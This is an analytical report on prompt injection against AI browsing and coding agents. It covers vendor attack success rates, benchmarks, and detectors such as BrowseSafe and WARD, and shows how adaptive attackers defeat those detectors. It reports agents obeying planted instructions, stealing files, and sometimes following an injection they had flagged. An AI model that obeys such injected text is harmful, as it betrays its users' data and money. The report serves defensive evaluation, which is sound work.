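The researchers tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, showing each model the pages in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models such as GPT. In some runs, the injection failed only because the page was too long for the model to process, so it produced no usable answer. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

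These models could not click or buy anything, and most of the injections were not written for browsing agents. The rate is therefore weak evidence about the risk from an attacker who targets a particular AI browser, as Zenity Labs and LayerX did in their demonstrations.

The closest evidence from real use involves coding agents. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* described a study of 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, technology firms and other large companies. On 120 of them, documentation written for AI agents pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and supplied harmless software that would report back when installed. Within an hour it reported from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more installations followed.

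Agents at real companies had evidently acted on text from a website without checking where it led. However, the text was faulty documentation, not a planted attack, and installing software is part of a coding agent's normal work.

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a clearer example of criminal intent, a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with planted text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an ad-checking system in actual use.

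### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell software that produces prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for it on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, documents, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI agents, and some sellers plan to put injections into online advertisements. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) brought Proofpoint's findings to wider attention in August.

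Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of its examples as the seller intended. The advertisements show that the sellers expect a market, but not how many people have bought the tools or whether any buyer has hijacked an agent. Proofpoint, which sells email security, acknowledges that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation. It suspects that criminals have been slow to change methods because deceiving people still works well.

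### Why losses may go unrecorded

People may have lost money or data to a hijacked agent without anyone recognising the cause.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the operator may have chosen prices of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A user who notices a $3 charge may take it for a forgotten subscription. The agent pays from the user's browser with the user's card, so the bank has little to distinguish the payment from an ordinary purchase. If the user complains, the bank may record the payment as card fraud without mentioning an agent. Data theft is even harder to notice because the user still has the data.

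A prompt injection may be gone from a web page by the time someone investigates. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the injections they had found in the body of web pages, and about a third no longer appeared. Some were gone because the site's operator had taken down a listing or changed a form.

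## Claude for Chrome: training, scanning and published success rates

Attacks on the live web leave few records, so the most detailed figures on how often browsing agents follow planted instructions come from the companies that build the agents. Anthropic publishes more of these figures than its rivals. Its reports on new versions of Claude, the model behind Claude for Chrome, usually give the success rate of prompt injections in a browser, with and without safeguards. In July 2026 the reported rate with safeguards fell to zero, and one news site suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem.

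### Training, detectors and red teaming

Anthropic's first layer of defence is training Claude to resist injections. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives a model practice tasks, scores what it does and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Claude practises on simulated web pages that contain injections and is rewarded when it recognises the planted instructions and refuses to follow them, even if they sound urgent or official.

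The second layer consists of detectors that scan all untrusted content entering the model's context, including text, images and misleading buttons. If a detector flags something, an intervention steers Claude's behaviour from that point. Anthropic describes the intervention only briefly, but it matters because a correct flag is useless if the model still obeys the injection.

Anthropic has since added a setting called auto mode, which also checks what the agent does. One detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects web pages and other incoming material before the model acts on them. Another checks each action the model proposes and blocks dangerous ones. An attack has to get past both to succeed. If each detector missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, one attack in a hundred would get through. More would get through if attacks that got past the first detector also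 tended to get past the second.

Anthropic also employs people to attack the browsing agent continuously, and it takes part in red-teaming contests run by others. It reports that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. Red teaming shows Anthropic where the other layers of defence are weak, though it doesn't block attacks by itself.

### The first results, November 2025

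In November 2025, Anthropic tested four models against an automated adaptive attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, a simulated browsing task with an attack planted in it. Anthropic then calculated the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each model, counting only those the model encountered.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With the new safeguards |
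|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The safeguards Anthropic used when it first launched the extension barely reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5, while the new ones cut it by more than four fifths. The new safeguards also brought the rates for all four models, which otherwise differed much more, to within about one percentage point of each other. Better training made Opus 4.5 harder to hijack than Sonnet 4.5, but the new safeguards made a larger difference.

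Based on these results, Anthropic released the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan. It still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and a 1% success rate a meaningful risk. The rates are per attack, so an attacker who kept trying would have a higher chance of success, but Anthropic did not publish the share of environments in which its attacker eventually succeeded.

### The rates in later system cards

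With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The cards cover several kinds of agent, whose results can differ greatly. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a coding test, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

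The last two figures almost certainly count scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, because they match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. A reader who took 57.1% as the share of attempts that succeeded would greatly overestimate how often a single attack gets past the safeguards.

The series of browser results resumes in May with those for Claude Opus 4.8, which VentureBeat also reported. By then Anthropic was using attacks by professional red teamers, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. The table below gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

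| Date | Model | Scenarios, with ten attempts in each | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 0.08%, auto mode |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 | 3.70% | 0%, auto mode |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 110 | 2.09% | 0%, auto mode |
| September 2026 | Fable 5 | 110 | 6.04% | 0.09%, auto mode |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 0%, auto mode |

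Anthropic changed the attacker, the scenarios and the number of attempts between its November and May tests, so the rise in attack success rate from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 does not show that Claude became easier to hijack. On the May test, the older Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.8, at 50.7%.

The May and July figures are probably comparable, because Opus 4.8 scored 31.5% without safeguards both times, which suggests that Anthropic used the same scenarios. Opus 5 was far more resistant than its predecessor. With safeguards, Opus 4.8 went from about six successful attempts out of 1,290 in May to one in July. Improved safeguards may explain the drop, but numbers this small can also change by chance.

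Resistance did not improve steadily from one release to the next. Attacks on Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, succeeded 5.9% of the time without safeguards in May, but attacks on the later Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time in July. Sonnet 5, which belongs to a less capable line than Opus 5, had the lowest rate, at 0.93%. Extended thinking sometimes made models more vulnerable. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time with it and 17.8% without it.

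In September, Anthropic cut the number of scenarios to 110 and began to include fallbacks, in which an older Claude model answers in place of Fable 5.1. A fallback happens when separate classifiers flag a request as involving cyberattacks or biology. Fallbacks occurred in about 16% of the browser attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly 12% of the attempts with a fallback succeeded, compared with about 0.9% of the rest. Nearly all of the 21 were attacks on Opus 4.8. This safeguard against misuse had made the product easier to hijack, and Anthropic has said it is working on the problem. It also checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

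Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and, on 9 November, Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new system card again has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The September rates describe earlier models and are a poor guide to the newer ones, since the test has changed before.

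### How much zero successes can prove

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode in any of the 129 scenarios, but at 95% confidence the true hijack rate for scenarios of this kind could still be as high as about one in 44. This counts a scenario as hijacked if any of its ten attempts succeeds. If the scenarios are independent and each has a chance *p* of being hijacked, the chance of seeing no hijacks is (1 − *p*)¹²⁹, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3%.

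The safer upper limit is 2.3%, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all of them in 11 of the 129 scenarios. More than four in ten attempts succeeded in those 11. Ten attempts in one scenario therefore provide much less information than one attempt in each of ten scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would ignore this and lower the limit to about 0.23%. For the 110 scenarios in the September test, the limit equivalent to 2.3% is about 2.7%.

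Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and they are not a random sample of what an agent will meet on the web. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web are probably much weaker than those in the test, and an attacker who studies Claude for Chrome for a month might produce much stronger ones.

Anthropic warns in both system cards that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall for new ones. In July it described its browser test as adaptive, and VentureBeat had written in May of an attacker that adapted in real time. But the September card says Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones. This is closer to a fixed set than to an attacker who learns from each failure. Anthropic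 did not explain in July how it had produced the attacks for the 129 scenarios, but they may well have come from a similar process.

The two zeros also come from tests with auto mode on, which not every user has enabled. Anthropic ran the tests in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, which can control Chrome in the same way as the extension. Cowork always scans incoming content, even without auto mode, but Anthropic tested browsing only with no safeguards or with the full set. Neither card reports the attack success rate for Cowork without auto mode, where protection is somewhere between the two.

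The browser results do not include false alarms either. A safeguard that blocked every action would also score zero, so the attack success rate doesn't measure how much useful work auto mode prevents.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers to build a benchmark from the attacks. The version in the July system card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models. The attacks were meant to cause serious, irreversible harm, such as stealing private data or making an unintended payment.

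The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts. For Opus 5, without safeguards designed for prompt injection, this was 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after 15. For Opus 4.8, it was 5.5% after 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, and a single attempt on it was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5.

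By September, the same Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 4.8% after 15 attempts. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks to the test set, and the results now included fallbacks. Fable 5.1 did best on the larger set, at 1.0%. The best result for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%.

These rates are some of the best evidence that Anthropic's training has made Claude harder to hijack than competing models. But the scenarios cover coding, software tool use and control of a computer through its screen, and none specifically tests a browsing agent. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, yet nearly 30% of attempts in the browser test succeeded against it without safeguards. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on Gray Swan's July benchmark but far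 better in the browser test.

Gray Swan's attacks are also a fixed set, although the company adds to it regularly. Models that people attacked directly in the contests usually do worse on the benchmark, because the attacks target their weaknesses. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison to make it fairer. The same effect could make its newer models look safer than they are in the browser test, since the red teamers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7.

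In an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks were much more likely to succeed when the attacker could keep trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic has since stopped reporting this family of tests because its recent models had scored close to the maximum for several releases, so the results no longer distinguished between them.

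### The claim that browser injection is solved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, published after the July system card, credited Opus 5 in its headline but explained that the model's score of zero successful attacks depended on auto mode. With auto mode, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also scored zero, and only one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, around 30% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so auto mode must have stopped nearly all of those. Any credit for solving the problem would therefore belong to the safeguards.

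*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an earlier test of auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. By the same arithmetic as before, this was compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.1%. Johann Rehberger, an experienced security researcher, then developed his own attack and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts. Both results can be correct, because the 4.1% limit applied only to attacks like those in the test. However, Rehberger's sample was small, and a coding agent can do things that a browsing agent can't.

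Anthropic's own coding tests show a similar jump. They use Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, which learns from its attempts and makes 200 in each of 40 coding scenarios. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards. In September the rate was 2.68%, partly because the results now included fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5. With the detector for incoming content switched on, the rate was 18.21%. The stronger version succeeded at least once in every scenario, with or without the detector.

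The stronger Shade had been trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this set-up highly permissive and argues that real attackers do not know exactly what they are attacking and risk discovery if they keep trying. This is a reasonable objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast, but it is weaker for a consumer product because an attacker can also subscribe to Claude and practise in private. Anthropic has not reported a browser test with an attacker trained in this way, and its coding results do not include the part of auto mode that blocks dangerous actions.

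The same test suggests that separate layers may not fail independently. The detector for incoming content removed about 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 5 but only 19% of those on Sonnet 5, which had resisted far more attacks on its own. Attacks good enough to succeed against Sonnet 5 were apparently good enough to get past the detector too. If the two halves of auto mode also tend to miss the same attacks, a strong attack could defeat both more easily than their separate failure rates suggest.

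Researchers outside Anthropic have also hijacked its finished products. VentureBeat reported that days after Claude Cowork launched in early 2026, the security company PromptArmor used an injection to steal confidential files from it without the user approving anything. The attack worked on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic had advised users to watch for suspicious actions, which Willison thought unfair to ask of non-programmers. Zenity Labs demonstrated its hijack of Claude at Black Hat in August, within weeks of the Opus 5 system card. The attacks show that researchers who choose their own methods continue to succeed, though they don't refute the published success rate of zero, because the researchers may have used other models or settings.

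A bug bounty would test the browser safeguards against outsiders, whom the company pays to report weaknesses. Anthropic ran a one-week bounty for prompt injection on Opus 4.8, but VentureBeat did not report the results. Earlier system cards had included bounty results. In July, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 and promised to add its results later. The prompt-injection section of the September card reports no bounty for Fable 5.1.

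In the tests, Opus 5 resisted most attacks that had worked on Opus 4.8, and auto mode stopped nearly all of the rest. A hijack is therefore probably unlikely for someone whose agent meets only the crude injections now common on the web. The tests don't show that a skilled attacker with time to experiment would fail, and the coding results suggest that such an attacker might often succeed. Anthropic doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and OpenAI expects the risk to persist.

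### What other developers publish

In May, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four large developers and found that each developer measured prompt injection differently. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported one robustness score, 0.963, for known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to other services. An earlier model had scored 0.998. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than before but gave no rate. Meta tested its separate protective software on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, and the software cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

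OpenAI has published more recent scores for GPT-6 Sol, which Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* as 99.99% robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded. Comparing this with the 2.64% for Fable 5.1 in a browser without safeguards means very little, because the companies used different attacks and tasks.

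Independent tests could measure the models on the same scale. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tries to do this for long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that the models are vulnerable, while Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

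The published rates can also mislead companies that build their own browsing agents on Claude. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applied to Anthropic's own products with all their safeguards. A company that connects to the model directly doesn't get those safeguards, so the 31.5% is the more relevant figure until it adds its own defences.

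## BrowseSafe: a detector that reads pages before the agent does

Anthropic publishes how often attacks get past its detectors, but not how often those detectors flag harmless pages. Perplexity, the maker of Comet, has published both error rates for its own detector, and released the model and its test pages. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) described the detector in November, three months after Brave published its account of the Reddit attack on Comet. The detector caught 84% of malicious test pages and raised few false alarms. About half of the test pages were malicious, but malicious pages are so rare on the web that nearly all of the detector's alarms there would be false.

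### Building realistic pages

Earlier tests of detectors mostly used short texts with a one-line attack. A detector can do well on these by learning a few typical phrases, then fail on a real page, where buttons, notices and help text also tell the reader to do things. To make their pages more realistic, the researchers studied 100,000 anonymised results from a browsing agent with millions of users. They then built each test page in four steps:

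1. They took text from a real website and removed identifying details.
2. They wrapped it in HTML, the code that gives a web page its structure, using one of eight styles.
3. They added harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as the labels and notes that ordinary websites keep in their code.
4. On about half of the pages, they inserted an attack.

This produced 14,719 pages, 11,039 for training detectors and 3,680 for testing them. Of the 11 types of attack, five are blunt commands, four exploit an agent's uncertainty about roles and authority, and two avoid the patterns that detectors usually look for. The nine placements are either in code that the browser does not display or in a passage of visible text that a language model rewrote to include the attack.

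Without the harmless lookalikes in step 3, models in training just memorised the vocabulary of attacks. In tests of more than 20 existing models, average balanced accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages with no lookalikes to 81.2% on pages with three. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious pages caught and the share of harmless pages passed.

### From page to verdict

Developers mark every tool that can return text written by strangers, such as those that fetch web pages, emails or calendar entries. Whenever the agent uses one of these tools, the detector checks the result. It reads the raw content instead of an AI-written summary, because an attacker may have influenced the summary or the summary may omit the injection.

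The detector is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, fine-tuned on the training pages. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, which keeps it fast. The system splits a long page into chunks, checks them simultaneously, and flags the whole page if any chunk is suspicious. The agent's own model starts planning its next step while the check runs, so the check adds little delay.

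When the detector flags a page, the harness withholds it and gives the agent a short notice explaining what happened. The agent can then try another route and tell the user. If it received only an error message, it might assume the fault was temporary and reload the page. The notice leaves out the injected text because the agent might obey it while trying to explain the danger, and an attacker could use the explanation to improve the next attempt. For borderline pages, the researchers suggest asking a slower model that reasons before answering.

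### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of malicious pages that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, or very high precision by flagging only the most obvious attacks, so researchers often combine the two in a score called F1. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

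| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 97.8% | 84.1% | 0.904 | Under 1 second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 93.5% | 80.1% | 0.863 | 23 to 36 seconds |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 79.2% | 0.855 | About 2 seconds |
| PromptGuard-2, a small open detector | 98.3% | 22.1% | 0.360 | 0.19 seconds |

If half of the 3,680 test pages were malicious, BrowseSafe caught about 1,550 attacks, missed about 290 and raised about 35 false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught slightly more of the attacks (86.6%), but nearly a quarter of its flags were wrong. Sonnet 4.5 refused to classify several hundred pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag.

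The Decoder's news article *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* confused these measures. It gave BrowseSafe a "detection rate of 91 percent", which matches its balanced accuracy. It also wrote that PromptGuard-2 detects 35% of attacks, but the 35% is an F1 score, and PromptGuard-2 caught about 22% of attacks.

BrowseSafe had an advantage over the general models because it had trained on pages made the same way as the test pages. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. They also retrained the detector with parts of the data left out. Its F1 was 0.935 on unfamiliar websites. On unfamiliar types of attack it was 0.863, no better than Sonnet 4.5 without special training, and on unfamiliar placements it fell to 0.788, well below GPT-5.

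Across all the models, balanced accuracy was also lower for attacks written to resemble ordinary page text (74.6%) than for blunt commands (84.9%). BrowseSafe ignores images, although Brave had disclosed an injection in Comet's screenshots only a month earlier.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an agent service reads a million pages, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any rare attack.

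In general, if *m* is the share of pages that are malicious, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rm* ÷ (*rm* + *f*(1 − *m*)).

The same detector would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set that was half malicious, but only 0.9% on the million pages.

The next table lowers the false-alarm rate and leaves the other invented inputs unchanged. The last column adds a hypothetical user whose agent reads 200 harmless pages a day.

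| Harmless pages flagged | False alarms per million pages | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | Two a day |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 8% | One every 5 days |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 47% | One every 50 days |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 90% | One every 500 days |

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm does. If security staff must investigate each alarm, they will probably want at least half to be real, which requires a rate of about 0.009%. If an alarm only interrupts the user, the number of interruptions matters more than the share of alarms that are real, and one interruption every 50 days is probably tolerable. A rate near 0.01% would be usable in either case.

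BrowseSafe's false-alarm rate is far above 0.01%. The researchers set its threshold for a rate of 1%, and its published scores imply about 1.7% on the test set. They suggest that systems able to handle flags efficiently could accept 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks. For the hypothetical user, 5% would mean ten blocked pages a day. A higher rate makes more sense if a flag only triggers a second check, but that check would have to be very accurate to bring the final rate down to 0.01%.

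Splitting a page into chunks makes false alarms more likely, because each chunk can trigger one. If each of five chunks has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page has a 4.9% chance. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the extreme example of a 2,000-word document checked in 402 pieces, where a 1% false-alarm rate per piece becomes 98% for the document. BrowseSafe's published scores appear to come from whole pages, so its false-alarm rate on long pages in use could be higher than those scores suggest.

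Researchers have found the same effect with real detectors. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one detector's precision fell from 89% to 7% when the share of samples that were injections dropped from 10% to 0.1%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors that look for signs of a hijack in an agent's behaviour. With attacks in 2% of cases, one of them raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. It wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of deliberately difficult ones, so the number of false alarms depends on the kind of harmless material as well as the amount.

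Malicious pages may be even rarer than in the invented example. Khodayari and colleagues' count of one page in 124,000 would mean about eight per million, and most of those were not designed to steal anything. But agents don't visit pages at random, and an attacker may target a busy forum or a popular search result.

### BrowseSafe++: injections from real traffic

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) replaced most of the artificial attacks with real ones. The team collected pages that a browsing agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and keyword searches supplied the rest. Removing duplicates left nearly 1.1 million candidates. Three AI models each voted twice on whether a page contained an injection, and a page needed at least four of the six votes to pass. 58,036 pages, or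 5.3%, did.

This isn't the classifier's precision, because many of the candidates came from keyword searches, but the figures set an upper limit on the share of its flags that the vote confirmed. Removing duplicates eliminated about 59,000 pages, so at least 544,000 different pages came from the classifier. Even if all 58,036 confirmed injections were among them, the vote confirmed at most about 11% of the pages the classifier flagged. The voting models can make mistakes too, but the figure suggests that false alarms greatly outnumbered real injections in actual use.

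The finished benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair contains a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector cannot succeed by learning that malicious pages tend to cover certain topics. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a live website. The researchers kept the injected text unchanged and rewrote the page around it to protect privacy.

Every live injection has a date, usually the day the classifier detected it. By the end of 2025, the researchers had seen 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal. By September 2026 there were 614, so a test set frozen at the end of 2025 would have missed over a fifth of them. Researchers could use the dates to train a detector on older attacks and test it on newer ones, though the team does not report such a test for its own detector.

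The pages and injections cover about 80 languages, but the injections on 89% of the malicious pages are at least partly in English. In about a quarter of the pairs of page and injection, the two have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is in another language.

BrowseSafe++ also provides each page as HTML, Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (a structured outline first designed for screen readers) and a screenshot. Agents differ in which of these they read. The team trained two new detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, each with only 0.8 billion parameters. Together they are called BrowseSafe-Guard. The table compares them with GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models on text.

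| View of the page | BrowseSafe-Guard F1 | Harmless pages flagged | GPT-6 Astra F1 | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.983 | 1.35% | 0.916 | 14.3% |
| Markdown | 0.933 | 7.40% | 0.913 | 15.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 0.930 | 5.77% | 0.916 | 13.8% |
| Screenshot | 0.933 | 6.08% | Not tested | Not tested |

A detector that works well on HTML may therefore raise several times as many false alarms when the agent reads Markdown. A stricter setting lowered the false-alarm rates for the three text views to between 0.8% and 1.2%, but also reduced recall somewhat. Those rates are still about a hundred times the usable rate in the invented example. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models.

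The team also asked 15 general models to carry out a task on each malicious page, and compared their behaviour with their answers in a separate detection test. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had recognised that injection in the detection test. A model that can spot injections therefore will not necessarily ignore them while it works.

### WebAgentGuard and WARD

Two other detectors from 2026 came from overlapping teams based mainly at the National University of Singapore. Both read the screenshot as well as the page's text, and run alongside the agent so that the check can finish before the agent has chosen its next action.

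*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on about 5,400 web pages that GPT-5 generated on 164 topics. The detector writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it flags an attack, the harness pauses the agent's action and asks the user to approve it, and the task ends if the user refuses. On pages made in the same way as the training data, the larger version caught 98.4% of attacks with no false alarms. On three outside benchmarks it caught between 88% and 94%. In some of the failures, the detector's reasoning identified the injection early on but later left it out, and the detector passed the page.

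A month later, *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on far more data, about 177,000 samples from 709 web addresses and ten simulated services such as email and social media. The detector first learned to recognise ordinary injections. It then trained on attacks aimed at the detector itself, which can also be fooled because it reads the attacker's text. Finally, an automated attacker rewrote its attacks until some got through, and the detector trained on those.

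| Result in WARD's tests | WebAgentGuard, larger version | WARD, larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught on WARD's own test set | 85.2% | 99.7% |
| Attacks caught on an outside benchmark of pop-ups | 76.1% | 100% |
| Harmless steps flagged, with a GPT-4o agent | 13.1% | 0.25% |
| Drop in harmless tasks completed | 7.9% | 0.25% |

The false-alarm rates come from 802 tasks on simulated websites. WARD's rate of 0.25% is by far the lowest here, but it would still produce about 2,500 false alarms in the hypothetical million pages, compared with at most 100 true ones.

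WARD is also small enough to keep up with the agent, at about 2.4 seconds per check. WebAgentGuard reports 2.2 to 3.2 seconds for its detector, but in WARD's tests even the smaller version of that detector took 8.8 seconds per step on harmless tasks. A GPT-4o agent took only 4.8 seconds, so it would have had to wait for the detector.

Cao, Chen and colleagues also tested the original BrowseSafe, which raised no false alarms on their test set but caught only 19.4% of the attacks, compared with 84.1% on its own test set. The comparison is somewhat unfair because some of the attacks appeared only in screenshots, which BrowseSafe cannot read. Still, every detector in this section has done much better on pages from its own developers than on at least some pages from elsewhere. A company choosing a detector should therefore test it on pages that neither the company nor the developers used for training.

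### When the attacker adapts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested BrowseSafe-Guard against an adaptive attacker. They used BrowseSafe-Guard to protect an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite across 1,024 tasks. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with their original injections, which succeeded on only 1.4% of tasks. An automated attacker then used feedback from the agent to revise each failed injection, for up to 64 attempts in total.

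| Share of tasks on which an attack succeeded | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |

These rates count tasks in which the attack succeeded at least once. The detector slowed attacks, raising the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. It cut the success rate within 64 attempts from 82% to 67% for attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message. It also blocked 6.9% of harmless pages and reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

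WARD resisted adaptive attacks much better in its developers' tests. With ten attempts, an automated attacker succeeded on about 3% to 6% of samples. The websites were new, but the same attack system had helped train WARD. A second test, with a different attacker and ordinary text tasks, produced similar results.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, University of Utah, November 2026) reports very different results. It measures how often an agent completed the attacker's goal before a defence intervened. Against an agent that used both screenshots and page code, fixed attacks succeeded in 89.3% of runs with no defence and 87.0% with the larger version of WARD, so this version gave almost no protection on these unfamiliar pages. Once the attacker adapted, the success rate against it was 92.0%.

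SnapGuard, a detector that examines only screenshots, lost far more protection because it had started with much more. Fixed attacks succeeded in 15.9% of runs against it, and adapted ones in 80.6%. For an agent that used only screenshots, the rate rose from 24.3% to 78.3%. The attacker knew how each detector worked and had at most ten rounds to improve each page, but had no access to the detector's internal parameters.

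## ChatGPT Atlas: automated attack testing and user confirmations

A detector that blocks familiar attacks can become much less effective once an attacker adapts. To address this, OpenAI built its own adaptive attacker and used it to test ChatGPT Atlas, the AI browser it released in October 2025. It also assumed that some attacks would still succeed, so it added measures to limit what a hijacked agent could do. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026 and moved the browsing agent into the ChatGPT desktop application, where some safeguards are different.

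### Training an attacker to find failures

Atlas's Agent Mode was a version of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had released in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how well the model resisted injections without its other safeguards. It ignored 99.5% of planted instructions on artificial web pages and 95% in scenarios that came from red teaming. It resisted data theft less often, 78% of the time when the data was already in its context and 67% when it would have had to fetch the data first. A version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier agent, had scored higher on that last test, at 75%.

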